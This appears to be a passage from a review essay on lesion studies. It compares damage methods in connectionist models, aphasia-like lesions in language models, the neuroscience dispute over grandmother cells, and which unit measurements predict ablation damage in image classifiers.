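The second task was to classify logical arguments built on "if … then", "or" and "not both … and". Here the errors caused by removing a unit matched what the unit responded to less closely. In the Gaussian network, unit 6 specialised in detecting "not both", and removing it caused 192 errors on "not both" problems and none on the others. Removing unit 5 caused 192 errors on "if … then" problems and none on the others, even though the unit had responded to both "if … then" and "not both". Presumably other units could handle "not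 both" without it. Medler and colleagues conclude that someone who saw only the deficits would have misunderstood the network's structure.

They also tested the variance of each unit's activation, without the weights, as a predictor. The table gives R², the share of the variation in errors between lesions that this variance accounts for.

| Network | R² for total errors | Reliable? |
|---|---|---|
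| Rules task, Gaussian units | 0.78 | yes |
| Logic task, Gaussian units | 0.81 | yes |
| Logic task, sigmoid units | 0.13 | no |

If damage depended on outgoing weights and not on activation, the first two figures should be close to zero. The third shows that the predictor does not work for every type of unit. One possible reason is that a sigmoid unit's activation can stay high on most inputs, so zeroing it removes a large constant that the variance doesn't measure. Medler and colleagues did not test this explanation or add the outgoing weights to the predictor. Each of the logic figures comes from a single network with nine hidden units, so the contrast may also be partly due to chance.

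### Damage to units and damage to weights

Forcing activations to zero is only one way to damage a model. Guest, Caso and Cooper (2020), in *On Simulating Neural Damage in Connectionist Networks*, surveyed the field and found five methods in common use, which modellers had mostly treated as interchangeable. The table shows, by simple arithmetic, how each method changes a contribution *wa*, where *e* is a random number and *s* is a factor between 0 and 1.

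| Damage | Change in the contribution | Connections affected |
|---|---|---|
| Removing a unit | −*wa* | all those leaving the unit |
| Cutting a connection | −*wa* | that one only |
| Adding noise to a weight | *ea* | that one only |
| Adding noise to an activation | *we* | all those leaving the unit |
| Scaling down the weights | −(1 − *s*)*wa* | all in the network |

Removing a unit has the same effect as cutting all its outgoing connections, but adding noise to its activation differs from adding noise to its outgoing weights. The immediate effect of adding noise of a given size to an activation depends on the outgoing weight and not on how active the unit was, which matches the argument's claim about lesions. If the noise is added to the weight instead, the effect depends on the activation and not on the original weight. Cutting a connection with a weight of zero therefore has no effect,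 but adding noise to that weight disturbs the next layer whenever the unit is active.

Whether these differences show up in behaviour depends on the model. Guest and colleagues first studied a model of people's knowledge of objects, in which units for an object's name, appearance and verbal description connect to a central hub. Lambon Ralph and colleagues had earlier used it to explain why two diseases that affect much the same part of the brain have different symptoms. Semantic dementia tends to impair knowledge of all kinds of objects, while herpes encephalitis tends to impair knowledge of living things most. In their simulations, cutting connections produced the general loss, and adding noise to the weights produced the selective one.

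Guest and colleagues trained 20 networks on each of two sets of 48 objects. Set 1 came with a public version of the model, and they generated set 2 using the procedure in the model's original description. They applied many levels of damage to each network and tested whether it could still name animals and artefacts from their visual features. The table gives 95% confidence intervals for the gap in naming accuracy between artefacts and animals over all levels of damage. Positive numbers mean that the networks named animals less accurately than artefacts.

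| Damage | Set 1 | Set 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting connections | −0.001 to 0.007 | −0.022 to −0.016 |
| Adding noise to weights | 0.068 to 0.079 | 0.014 to 0.026 |
| Removing hub units | 0.001 to 0.014 | −0.019 to −0.006 |
| Scaling down weights | 0.007 to 0.014 | −0.017 to −0.011 |

With set 1, the earlier result held up. With set 2, only noise still impaired performance on animals more than on artefacts. Cutting connections impaired artefacts more, which is not the pattern of semantic dementia. Both effects kept the same direction on average over 20 versions of set 2, while removing units and scaling showed no clear difference between animals and artefacts.

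The two sets of objects looked very similar, but animals had about 42 features each in set 1 and about 36 in set 2, while artefacts had nearly the same number in both. When the team gave the animals in set 2 more features, the model behaved as it had with set 1. When connections are cut, the model is less likely to lose an animal's name if the animal has many features, but more likely to lose it if the animal resembles other animals. In set 1 these two effects happened to balance.

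Lambon Ralph and colleagues had attributed the general loss to cut connections, which they said "dims" the network's representations. This would make sense if the weights were mostly positive, but in the trained networks 43% to 54% of the weights in each group of connections were positive, so random cuts removed about as much inhibition as excitation. Scaling down all the weights should dim representations more directly, but it did not produce the predicted pattern either.

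In a second model, all but one type of damage produced the same kinds of mistakes. This network had learned to make tea and coffee as sequences of up to 37 small actions, and some of its units carried a record of what it had done so far. Guest and colleagues disturbed this record in 12 trained networks by adding noise to the activations, adding noise to the weights, cutting 5% of the connections or removing 5% of the units. With mild damage of any of these kinds, the networks tended to leave steps out of coffee making and add steps to tea making, because the two routines are alike except that coffee also requires adding cream. Scaling down the weights, by contrast, had no effect on coffee making until they fell below 88% of their original size, or on tea making until they fell below 49%, after which the networks omitted whole steps.

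The two kinds of noise had the same consequences in this model, even though one acts through the weights and the other through the activations. Mistakes like those patients make are therefore weak evidence about whether the weights or the activations are disrupted. When different kinds of damage do produce different deficits, as in the model of object knowledge, the training examples may explain why.

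### Language models with aphasia

Recent studies have revived this approach with language models. In *Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tried to imitate two language disorders that follow brain damage. People with Broca's aphasia speak haltingly and with simplified grammar, but understand relatively well. People with Wernicke's aphasia speak fluently but make little sense. They used OLMo, a conventional language model, and OLMoE, a related model in which each layer has 64 small sub-networks, called experts, and uses 8 of them to process each word or part of a word.

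They describe two kinds of lesion. One sets a component's output to zero. The other overwrites its weights with random numbers between −*b* and *b*, where

*b* = √(6 / (number of inputs + number of outputs))

Engineers use this range to initialize untrained networks because it keeps activations at a stable size from layer to layer. *Bridging Brains and Models* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper from much the same team, explains the choice. Injured brain tissue often remains active although it no longer does its job, so a component that outputs zero imitates it poorly. A component with random weights is still active, but its output no longer reflects what the model learned.

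To choose targets, the 2026 study trained copies of each model on transcripts from patients with one or the other disorder. It scored each component by multiplying its weights by their gradients during this training and summing the absolute values of the products. A weight's gradient contains the activation that the weight multiplies, so this score again combines weight and activation, though indirectly.

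The team then lesioned between 0.5% and 2% of the components and gave the models a text-only version of a standard clinical test, on which the maximum score is 100 and a score below 93.8 counts as aphasia. The intact models scored between 93.97 and 94.82. Scores fell steadily as the lesions grew, and fell further when the team lesioned the chosen components than when it lesioned the same number at random. In OLMoE, the Wernicke lesions lowered the score faster than the Broca lesions. In OLMo, the two curves converged, which the team attributes to a more distributed organisation.

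The intact models scored at most about one point above the clinical threshold, so the size of the drop is more informative than whether a model crossed it. The published score curves cover only the lesions with random weights. Wang and colleagues state that targeted lesions were more harmful than random ones under both methods, but they do not plot the two methods side by side. Their results therefore don't show whether silencing a component does more harm than leaving it active with random weights. Random weights could well be worse in some cases, because of the spoofing that Li and Janson describe.

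*Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, which appeared a few months later, casts doubt on the comparison with patients. The study zeroed some or all of the weights in one matrix at a time in five models with about a billion parameters each. It then scored the models' outputs and 6,000 samples of human language, most of them from people with aphasia, for the same symptoms. The meaning was unclear in 45.2% of the human samples and 14.4% of the models' outputs. Repetitive loops appeared in 10.9% of the human samples and 43.4% of the outputs, but the models always chose the most likely next word, which encourages loops. In a smaller set that speech experts had checked, 50 of 306 human texts and none of the 255 model texts fitted a classical aphasia syndrome.

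Each feed-forward layer in that study, the part of a language model that contains its neurons in the usual sense, has two matrices of incoming weights and one of outgoing weights. Damage to the outgoing matrix caused the most symptoms, though the team offers this finding only tentatively. The difference must come from partial damage, because completely zeroing any one of the three matrices reduces every neuron's contribution to zero.

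## Highly selective cells in the brain: the grandmother cell dispute

An experimenter can read every weight in an artificial network and silence any unit. A neuroscientist recording from a living brain usually has much less information, because an electrode shows when a cell fires but not how strongly it affects the cells it connects to. In some recordings, single cells in the human brain fire for one person or landmark and little else. Researchers have argued for decades about whether such a cell is the brain's representation of that person or landmark. The dispute matters here because one side's main objection is that activity is the wrong evidence to use.

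### An imaginary lesion

*Genealogy of the "Grandmother Cell"* (Gross, 2002) traces the name to a joke Jerry Lettvin told in his lectures at MIT around 1969. In the joke, a brain surgeon finds some 18,000 neurons that respond only to a mother and removes them all from Portnoy, the mother-obsessed hero of a Philip Roth novel. Afterwards Portnoy still knows what a mother is, but he has lost the idea of his own. The surgeon then moves on to grandmother cells.

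The term "grandmother cell" came to mean a neuron that responds only to one complex and meaningful thing. The Polish neurophysiologist Jerzy Konorski had seriously proposed much the same idea in 1967. Gross explains that the theory allows many such cells for one grandmother, so losing one or two might do no harm. He also classes them as "labelled lines", cells whose meaning comes from their connections rather than from a special pattern of firing. For example, a fibre in an eel's optic nerve signals light at one place because of where it is attached. Lettvin's joke is about what happens when the cells are gone, but the evidence that later revived the idea consists of recordings of neurons' activity.

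### What a cell responds to and what it codes for

Most of the human recordings come from people with epilepsy, whose doctors had implanted electrodes in the medial temporal lobe, a region important for memory. Cells there respond to only 1–3% of the pictures shown, according to the review *Single-cell recordings in the human medial temporal lobe*. In one session, a picture of Stonehenge triggered 45% of one cell's spikes. Researchers could use such cells to work out which person a patient was looking at, but usually not which picture of that person.

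The most famous of these cells responded to different pictures of the actress Jennifer Aniston. However, *How Human Single-Neuron Recordings Can Help Us Understand Cognition* reports that the cell did not respond when Aniston stood next to Brad Pitt, and did respond to Lisa Kudrow, who acted with her in *Friends*.

In *On the biological plausibility of grandmother cells* (2009), the psychologist Jeffrey Bowers argued that highly selective cells support theories with local representations. In answer to cases like Kudrow's, he wrote that what matters is whether a neuron codes for more than one thing, not whether it responds to more than one.

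Bowers illustrated this with the interactive activation model, which McClelland and Rumelhart published in 1981 to explain how people recognise four-letter words. The network's bottom layer has units for the strokes that make up letters, its middle layer has a unit for each letter in each of the four positions, and its top layer has a unit for each word. If the input is "blur", the "blur" unit becomes strongly active, and the "blue" unit becomes partly active because the two words share three letters. The "blue" unit responds to both words but, on Bowers's account, codes only for "blue". The network identifies a word when its unit's activation passes a threshold. Kudrow's face may have partly activated the Aniston cell in the same way that "blur" partly activates the "blue" unit.

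This makes the theory more plausible but also harder to test. If a cell responds to a second person, anyone can call the response partial activation unless the theory specifies the threshold beforehand. We know what each unit in the model codes for because the modellers labelled the units and set up their connections, but nobody has done this for the cells in a brain.

### Knowledge in the connections

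In *Locating Object Knowledge in the Brain* (2010), Plaut and McClelland complain that Bowers never defines "codes for". They suggest that the most sensible reading is that he means where the system stores its knowledge of a thing. That knowledge may be in the connections into and out of one unit or spread over the connections of many, but it is not in the activity. In the family of models that McClelland helped create, a pattern of activity is the network's interpretation of the current input, and the connection weights hold the knowledge that determines which pattern arises.

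Their example is the word "time" in the interactive activation model. The word activates four letter units, each of which also takes part in other words, so its representation at the letter level is distributed. But the information that these four letters make a word is stored only in the connections between the letter units and the "time" unit. Removing the "time" unit would stop the model from recognizing "time" as a word, whereas removing the letter unit for an initial *t* would weaken the support for every word that begins with *t*.

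A recording from the letter units would therefore show activity spread over many units, even though knowledge of the word depends on one unit that the recording missed. Distributed activity can arise whether the knowledge is held in one unit or across many. Selective activity is also ambiguous, because a cell that responds to only one of the tested faces may be one of millions that help recognise it.

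The example shows where the model stores a piece of knowledge. This is narrower than the similar claim that weights, not activations, determine the damage from a lesion. The effect of the lesion on a given input still depends on activity, because the "time" unit is inactive when the model reads "pool", so removing it changes nothing for that input.

Plaut and McClelland also doubt that the recorded cells are as selective as they seem. In one well-known experiment with 27 faces, a single neuron out of 850 in the temporal lobe responded strongly to one face and weakly to another. A supporter of local representation could say that the other 849 cells code for faces outside the test set, but the selective cell might also have responded to some of those faces. Experimenters cannot rule this out because they cannot test a cell with every possible stimulus.

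A group that recorded from human patients roughly estimated that each familiar thing activates about 2 in every 1,000 neurons in the medial temporal lobe. The region has about a billion neurons, so each thing would activate about 2 million of them. The group concluded that a neuron may respond to between 50 and 150 different things. Bowers suggested that these things might all be views of the same person. Plaut and McClelland replied that the underlying analysis put the share of distinct things that activate a neuron at 0.2% to 1%. If each neuron responded to just one thing, the brain could represent at most 1/0.002 = 500 things, which is far too few.

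The estimate extrapolates from the pictures that the patients saw. The experimenters deliberately chose familiar ones, so each cell may respond to fewer things than estimated. But the estimate would have to be too high by a very large factor for each cell to respond to only one thing.

They also argue that selective cells, even if plentiful, would not rule out distributed representations, because a distributed theory could also predict a selective response to a face. Networks that learn distributed representations do not have to use many units for each item. Where similar inputs need similar outputs, they tend to learn dense patterns, which help them to generalise. But two words or faces that look alike may have nothing else in common, so for these the networks tend to learn sparser patterns that keep the items apart. This requires larger weights to override the similarity of the inputs.

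### Three wirings for the same firing

Thomas and French (2016), in *Grandmother cells*, grant that perfectly selective cells exist and ask what they do. They imagine a machine that feeds a customer's body weight, cholesterol, heart rate and other measurements into a neural network, then serves pie, salad, noodles or steak. One extra output unit controls a small light that shows a different color for each meal. This unit learns its incoming weights in the same way as the units that serve the food, and an observer could predict the meal from it. But it has no connection to the serving mechanism, or only a very weak one, so removing it would not change what each customer is served.

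They argue that a grandmother cell could fit into the brain in three ways. It could be a dead end, which receives signals from the many cells that jointly represent grandmother but sends none to the neurons that produce behaviour, such as saying "Hi, Grandma". It could be a bottleneck, which provides nearly all the input to those neurons. Or it could be integrated, sending signals to those neurons alongside the many other cells, whose signals would be enough without it.

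The table gives invented numbers for the three cases. When grandmother appears, the selective cell has an activation of 1, and so does a group of less selective cells, treated here as one unit. The output neuron's activation is the sum of its inputs, up to a maximum of 1.

| Wiring | Weight from the selective cell | Weight from the other cells | Output when intact | Output without the selective cell |
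|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dead end | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Bottleneck | 1 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Integrated | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

An electrode in the selective cell would record the same thing in all three cases. In *The Value of Failure in Science*, Barwich (2019) makes a related criticism of the idea of grandmother cells, arguing that different mechanisms can produce the same localised response, so the label describes a response without explaining it.

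The outgoing weight is a better guide than the activity because it distinguishes the dead end from the bottleneck, but it does not distinguish the bottleneck from the integrated cell. Those two have the same activation and outgoing weight, but lesioning them has very different effects because the weight from the other cells differs. Lesioning the selective cell would not distinguish the dead end from the integrated cell either. Removing the other cells and leaving the selective cell in place would, because the output would fall to 0 with a dead end and stay at 1 with an integrated cell.

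Thomas and French think the integrated wiring is the most likely. They argue against the bottleneck because, if a few cells were the only route from seeing grandmother to recognising her, some people with brain damage should have lost the ability to recognise just one person, as Portnoy did. Thomas and French know of no such case. A review of 79 patients who had lost knowledge of particular categories found mostly broad losses, especially of living things. The most specific losses affected categories about as broad as animals or fruit and vegetables. People with prosopagnosia lose the ability to recognise faces in general, not one particular face.

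Strokes and head injuries usually destroy a lot of tissue, so they could hardly stop a patient from recognising one grandmother without affecting recognition of anyone else. Thomas and French anticipate this objection and point to early Alzheimer's disease, where the damage can be small. They add that cells with similar preferences lie close together, so a small patch of damage should sometimes destroy every cell for one person. But if the neighbours of the grandmother cells respond to similar faces, damage wide enough to destroy all the grandmother cells would probably impair recognition of some of those other faces too. And a patient who failed to recognise one acquaintance might never come to a neurologist's attention. The absence of cases counts against a bottleneck made of very few cells, but not decisively.

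### Trees and other things

Their other evidence comes from *Categorization of complex visual images by rhesus monkeys. Part 2* (Vogels, 1999). Vogels recorded from the anterior temporal cortex of two monkeys while they sorted colour pictures into trees and other things, including objects, places, flowers and ferns. About a quarter of the neurons were category-specific, meaning that they responded to pictures from only one of the two categories.

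Thomas, Van Hulle and Vogels (2001), in *Encoding of categories by noncategory-specific neurons in the inferior temporal cortex*, then asked which of the cells carried information about the category. They fed the responses of 219 neurons into a Kohonen network, a program that groups similar patterns without being given the right answers. Using only these responses, the program correctly classified whether the monkey had seen a tree about 83% of the time.

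Next they left some of the neurons out. The program did not do significantly worse without the 57 category-specific cells, but it did much worse without 49 more broadly tuned cells. The 49 cells responded to trees and to other things, but favoured one category over the other by at least seven pictures. The number of cells removed cannot explain the difference, since the second group was smaller.

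Thomas and French's explanation is that the category-specific cells were silent too often. Their index of the proportion of pictures to which a cell responded averaged 0.15 for the category-specific cells and 0.37 for all the recorded cells. When a cell that responds only to trees fires, the picture is certainly a tree. But no cell responded to every tree, and a given cell of this kind gave no information about most trees. A broadly tuned cell gives only weak evidence, but it does so for many more pictures, and the evidence from dozens of cells adds up to a fairly reliable answer. This goes against the idea that activity is irrelevant to importance, since how often the cells were active seems to have determined how useful they were to the program.

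The study is weaker evidence than Thomas and French suggest when they present it as clear support for their view that grandmother cells have no effect on behaviour. Thomas and colleagues removed neurons from the input to a computer program, not from the monkeys, which had sorted the pictures before the analysis began. The experiment shows that the remaining 162 recorded cells contained enough information to sort the pictures about as well, but it does not show which cells the monkeys used. The program learned its own weights from the recordings. The monkey's brain might have given the category-specific cells much stronger connections to the neurons that controlled its response, or none at all, and the same is true of the 49 cells that the program relied on.

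The retina shows how wide the gap can be between containing information about an object and recognising it. As Plaut and McClelland note for another purpose, the retina contains all the visual information needed to recognise an object, but it cannot recognise anything by itself because later areas have to transform the information first. A sufficiently powerful program might use the retina's activity to sort trees from other things, but that would not mean the retina can recognise trees.

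More recent work has the same limitation. *Distributed Temporal Coding of Visual Memory Categories in Human Hippocampal Neurons* analysed 721 neurons from 24 people and found that information about five categories of picture was spread across groups of cells. This result shows what a decoder can extract from those cells, but the study again involved no brain lesions.

### Bowers's replies

Bowers, in *The persistent and unreasonable confusion regarding grandmother cells*, objects that his critics keep refuting a theory that nobody holds. His main example is a 2017 paper by Chang and Tsao on how monkeys' brains represent faces. They found that each cell responded to one dimension of a 50-dimensional "face space" and that specifying a face took a pattern across about 200 cells. They concluded that single cells do not encode single faces. But the faces belonged to humans the monkeys did not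 know, and the grandmother cell theory predicts dedicated cells only for familiar things.

In *Researchers Keep Rejecting Grandmother Cells after Running the Wrong Experiments*, Bowers, Martin and Gale (2019) extend the complaint to the main evidence against the theory. They say this evidence consists of failures to find cells selective for unfamiliar stimuli. They want researchers to measure how selective units are in models that do contain grandmother cells, and compare the results with the selectivity of neurons responding to things the animal or person can identify.

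This is a fair criticism of the experiment on faces, but it barely weakens Thomas and French's argument, since they accept that the cells exist. It doesn't fully answer the tree experiment either, because the monkeys there had learned the category. Bowers could better defend his theory against that experiment by arguing that a tree cell should pass its threshold for any tree, and none of the recorded cells responded to all of them. Thomas and colleagues may therefore have removed 57 cells without removing a grandmother cell for trees. Bowers also agrees with other critics of Chang and Tsao that a program may decode a stimulus from cells that are unimportant for the function in question. This is the main weakness of the tree experiment as evidence about behaviour.

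The experiment that Bowers and colleagues propose would still compare activity with activity. It could support one kind of wiring over another only if models with different wirings predicted different degrees of selectivity, but models with dead-end, bottleneck and integrated cells all predict the same degree.

Plaut and McClelland's other objection was about what counts as one thing. People recognise a particular piece of toast they have never seen before, so they cannot be using a cell for that piece. A cell for toast in general would solve this, but it would respond identically to toast with butter and toast with Marmite. However many cells are added for subtypes, some distinction that matters in some situation will be missing. If every past piece of toast instead has its own cell, and all these cells contribute to recognising the next piece, the knowledge is no longer in any one place.

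Bowers replies that the brain needs a dedicated cell only for each thing a person can identify. Someone who cannot identify individual tulips needs just one cell for tulips, at the top of the visual hierarchy. He suggests that each tulip may look different because it activates a particular set of cells across all the levels below. This answers the objection that the brain would run out of cells. It also means that much of what a person sees in a tulip depends on a pattern over many cells, so the remaining disagreement is about how the brain identifies the flower as a tulip.

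### Reading one cell at a time

Asim Roy, who works on information systems, defends selective cells without relying on any claim about what happens when they are lost. In *A theory of the brain* (2012), he takes his definition of distributed representation partly from Simon Thorpe, who wrote in 1995 that one cannot interpret a single unit in such a code without knowing the states of the others. Roy therefore counts a cell as local if its activity has "meaning and interpretation" on its own, even if it responds to many higher-level things, as the letter units in the interactive activation model respond to many words.

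By this test, the brain has many local representations. Roy's examples include cells in the visual cortex that respond to lines at a particular angle and cells in the hippocampus that fire when an animal is in a particular place. In ferrets, the line-responsive cells made up 84% of the cells in one layer of the visual cortex. Roy later extended his argument to grandmother cells in *An extension of the localist representation theory* (2013).

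Roy's best evidence is an experiment by Cerf and colleagues with epilepsy patients. For each patient, the researchers found four neurons that each responded to a different picture. They then showed one of the pictures as a target, followed by an equal blend of the target and one of the others, and asked the patient to strengthen the target by thinking about it. Ten times a second, a computer adjusted the strength of each picture according to the neurons' firing rates. The target fully replaced the other picture in 596 of 864 trials (69%). The other picture replaced the target in 202 trials, and time ran out in 66. Roy concludes that when the Aniston cell fired, the computer could read the patient's thought from that cell, whatever the other three cells represented.

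The experiment does show that an outsider can interpret a single cell, at least within a small set of known pictures. But the computer took the place of the cell's outgoing connections, so the experiment would have worked equally well with a cell that had none.

Roy's test also classifies as local some codes that the standard definition calls distributed. Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart explained distributed representation using a code for a dot's position. In that code, an observer can infer roughly where the dot is from one active unit, whatever the other units are doing. If their definition is right, Thorpe's premise is too strong, and units in a distributed code can have meanings of their own, though these are too imprecise to identify the input.

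Roy cites the monkeys' tree cells as further evidence for his theory, while Thomas and French cite them as evidence that selectivity makes no difference to behaviour. The two readings are compatible. Some of the 57 category-specific cells fired only when the monkey was looking at a tree and the others only when it was not, but a program could still sort the pictures without any of these cells.

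## Image classifiers: which measurements predict the damage from a lesion

Researchers can remove units from an image classifier and test what it still recognises, an experiment nobody did with the tree cells in the monkeys' brains. From 2018 onwards, several teams removed units one by one or in groups, counted the pictures that the networks then got wrong, and looked for a measurement on the intact network that would have predicted the damage. They tried selectivity, activity and weight size. Their answers differed, partly because they measured damage in different ways.

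### Selectivity and overall accuracy

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, asked whether units that respond mainly to one class of picture matter more than units that respond to a jumble of classes. They gave each unit a selectivity index, adapted from neuroscience:

selectivity = (*m* − *r*) / (*m* + *r*)

Here *m* is the unit's average activation on the class that activates it most, and *r* is its average on all the others. A unit that averages 8 on cats and 1 on everything else has an index of 7/9, or 0.78. The index is 0 for a unit equally active on every class and 1 for a unit active on only one.

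They trained three kinds of network: a small one with two hidden layers to classify handwritten digits from MNIST, an 11-layer one to sort the small photographs of CIFAR-10 into ten classes, and a 50-layer one to sort ImageNet photographs into 1,000. In the two larger networks, they counted a whole filter as one unit. They set each unit to zero in turn and measured how much the network's error on new pictures increased.

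Selectivity predicted the damage poorly. In the digit network, its Spearman correlation with the damage was only 0.095. This measure compares two rankings and runs from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones. In the CIFAR-10 network the correlation was −0.428, so removing more selective units tended to do less damage. Most of this negative relationship came from the early layers, and there was none in the later ones. Depth may explain part of the correlation, because selectivity was higher in later layers, while lesions did more damage in early ones. Combining the layers would therefore give a negative correlation even if selectivity made no difference within any layer. In the ImageNet network, removing selective filters did no more harm than removing unselective ones.

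*Understanding deep learning through neuron deletion* (Morcos and Barrett, 2018), written for general readers, says that "cat neurons" are no more important than neurons whose activity is confusing. The technical paper also warns that methods based on highly selective units may be misleading.

The result is good evidence that easily described units need not be the important ones, but it is not evidence that activity is irrelevant, because the index is a ratio and cancels out the size of the activation. A unit that averages 0.08 on cats and 0.01 on everything else also scores 0.78, although zeroing it removes only a hundredth as much if the outgoing weights are the same. The index also ignores the outgoing weights, which are the other factor in a unit's contribution.

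Morcos and colleagues replaced activations with zero because using the mean did more damage when they removed many CIFAR-10 filters at once. This is surprising because, for a single unit, using the mean causes a smaller average squared change in the next layer's input. One possible reason is that accuracy depends on how many pictures a lesion affects. Suppose a filter's activation is 5 on one picture in ten and 0 on the rest. Setting it to zero changes the next layer's input on a tenth of the pictures, while setting it to its mean of 0.5 changes that input on all of them. The change is small for one filter, but hundreds of such changes could add up to many wrong answers.

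*Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (2018), a review that discusses these experiments, raises the question of what predicts a unit's importance if selectivity does not.

### Losses in single classes

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, confirmed the result but objected to measuring damage only by overall accuracy. They trained two convolutional networks, AlexNet and ResNet18, on ImageNet and on Places, a collection of pictures of 365 kinds of scene. One unit in the AlexNet trained on Places responded to beds. Removing it lowered overall accuracy from 50.6% to 50.4%, but lowered accuracy on youth hostels by 23 percentage points and on bedrooms by 15. Removing a unit that responded to waterfalls lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points.

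Overall accuracy barely reflects such losses because it is an average over 365 classes. A loss of 23 points in one class lowers the average by only 23/365, or 0.06 points. In the three layers of this network that Zhou and colleagues plotted, no single lesion lowered overall accuracy by as much as one point. Yet for more than half of the units in the last convolutional layer, lesioning the unit lowered accuracy on at least one class by more than 10 points.

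Zhou and colleagues also removed random combinations of units, by rotating the layer's activations and zeroing one coordinate of the result. The worst-hit classes lost less from these lesions than from removing single units. Chance alone would not explain this difference, although it would make the worst of 365 changes look bad with either kind of lesion.

They then compared the damage with four properties of each unit in the Places network. The first two were the selectivity index and the correlation between the unit's activation and the probability that the network gave to a class. The other two were how well the active regions of the picture matched a visual concept that people had labelled, such as "bed", and the L1 norm of the unit's own weights, which is the sum of their absolute values. The table shows whether lesions to units with more of each property did more or less damage.

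| Property of the unit | Damage to overall accuracy | Damage to the worst-hit class |
|---|---|---|
| Selectivity | less | more |
| Correlation with a class | less | more |
| Match with a visual concept | less | more, but a weaker relationship |
| L1 norm of its weights | more | more |

Removing selective units thus did less damage overall but more damage to a single class. Both findings make sense if a selective unit affects only a few classes, but strongly.

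A unit's responses also helped to predict which class would lose the most accuracy when the unit was removed. Zhou and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the selectivity of units in three copies of the network and tested it on units from two other copies. It predicted the correct class for 38.08% of the units, compared with about 0.3% for random guessing among 365 classes. The classifier was wrong for most units, but this result is still strong evidence against the claim that studying what activates a unit is useless.

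Morcos and a colleague, Leavitt, later questioned whether lesions could establish the value of selectivity. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) points out that a lesion shows whether a trained network relies on its selective units, not whether the network needed to develop them. Removing one unit can also be misleading if others carry the same information. So Leavitt and Morcos trained networks with a penalty on selectivity. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) reports that networks did not need to learn class selectivity, and that learning it sometimes made them perform worse. This fits with Zhou's results, because a network may need its bed detector to recognise bedrooms even if another network could learn to recognise them without one.

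### Active units and the classes that depend on them

Hayne, Suresh and colleagues (2022) examined selectivity and activation size together in *Much Easier Said Than Done*. They used four networks pretrained on ImageNet, testing AlexNet on 50 classes and VGG16, MobileNetV2 and ResNet101 on eight.

For each class and layer, they sorted the units into a four-by-four grid. They divided the units into four equal groups by selectivity, which they defined as the average activation on the class minus the average activation on other classes, and then divided each group into four by average activation on all pictures. They zeroed the units in one cell at a time and recorded how far the correct class fell in the network's ranking of possible answers. If the correct class dropped from first to fourth, the damage was three ranks.

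In all four networks, removing the cell with the most selective and most active units caused the largest fall. The pattern was clearest in AlexNet and VGG16, where few other cells mattered. In the other two networks, some other cells also mattered, and in MobileNetV2 the highly active cells were consistently important. The damage varied greatly between classes. In AlexNet, removing the most selective and active cell from one layer made "bookcase" fall by nearly 300 ranks, but no lesion made "junco", a small bird, fall by more than 60.

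Hayne and colleagues also trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to identify the class from the activations of one cell's units. The probes worked best on two kinds of highly selective units, those that were much more active on the class than on other pictures and those that were much less active on it. But removing the less active units did not stop the network from recognising the class, even though the probes could identify the class from them.

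The way the grid works explains much of this. A unit with a high average on all pictures and a large difference in favour of the class must have a high average on pictures of that class. Zeroing such units therefore removes a lot of the network's activity on the pictures Hayne and colleagues used to measure the damage. Units that prefer other classes are often nearly inactive on these pictures, so zeroing them removes little. The network might still recognise a junco partly by the inactivity of units that respond to cars. Zeroing those units cannot test this, but replacing their activations with their averages could.

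This is direct evidence that the size of the damage depends on activity. It does not show that outgoing weights are irrelevant, because Hayne and colleagues did not measure them. They also removed whole groups of units, and differences between individual weights would tend to average out within a large group.

Comparing one lesion's effects across many classes separates the two factors more cleanly, because the units' outgoing weights stay the same. Prince, Alvarez and Konkle (2024) made this comparison in *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions*. They trained AlexNet without labels to produce similar outputs for altered copies of the same picture and to keep the dimensions of those outputs independent. They then found the units that responded most to faces, bodies, scenes or written words, using the same pictures that neuroscientists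 use to find brain regions selective for these categories. To measure recognition, they trained a separate set of weights to classify images into the 1,000 ImageNet classes from the network's final activations.

Removing each group of units harmed recognition of different classes. ImageNet has no class for faces, but removing the face units harmed recognition of several dog breeds and of objects usually pictured with people, such as seat belts. Removing the word units harmed recognition of padlocks, wallets and insects. On the ten classes that suffered most without the face units, top-five accuracy (the share of images for which the right class was among the top five guesses) fell by an average of 53.2 points. Removing the scene units raised accuracy on the same classes by 2.4 points.

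Within each group, the classes that had activated the units most tended to lose the most accuracy. The correlation between a class's mean activation of the group and its change in accuracy averaged −0.57, negative because more activity went with a larger loss. When Prince and colleagues removed random groups of the same size, the correlation was close to zero. Random groups contain units with varied preferences, so removing them harmed the classes about equally and left little variation for activity to predict.

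The removed units' outgoing weights were the same for every picture, so they cannot explain these differences between classes. The differences must come from the activity of the removed units, the activity of the rest of the network, or how close each class already was to being misclassified. Activity is therefore a reasonable guide to which inputs a lesion will affect, but a less reliable guide to which of two units is more important, because the units' weights also differ.

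### Incoming weights

In Zhou and colleagues' experiments, the L1 norm was the only property that correlated with more damage on both measures. Engineers had already used it to choose which filters to delete when shrinking networks. Morcos and colleagues used the norm to test indirectly whether selectivity predicts importance, reasoning that if selectivity did, selective filters should have large norms. In their ImageNet network, selectivity and norm were unrelated, and in their CIFAR-10 network, selective filters tended to have smaller norms.

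The norm may have worked partly as a measure of activity, since it sums the weights into a unit, not those out of it, and larger incoming weights usually produce larger activations. Its success is therefore not clear evidence that weights determine importance. The norm can't be reliable in general, because rescaling a unit changes its incoming weights without changing the effect of removing it. It presumably worked in Zhou's networks because their units had fairly similar scales after training.

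Chen and colleagues overlook this comparison when they write that none of the studies closest to theirs, including Zhou's, tested the size of weights. Their new contribution is the test of individual weights, where size predicted the damage much less well.

Meyes, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*, looked at how much a unit's incoming weights had changed during training. They trained a network with 20 units in its first hidden layer and 10 in its second to read MNIST digits. The intact network classified 94.6% of digits correctly. Removing one unit in the first layer lowered accuracy by 44.5 percentage points, while removing another lowered it by only 1.4. A third unit had an easily described role, since removing it mainly harmed recognition of the digit 1, but overall accuracy fell by 11.6 points, so the unit was not unusually important.

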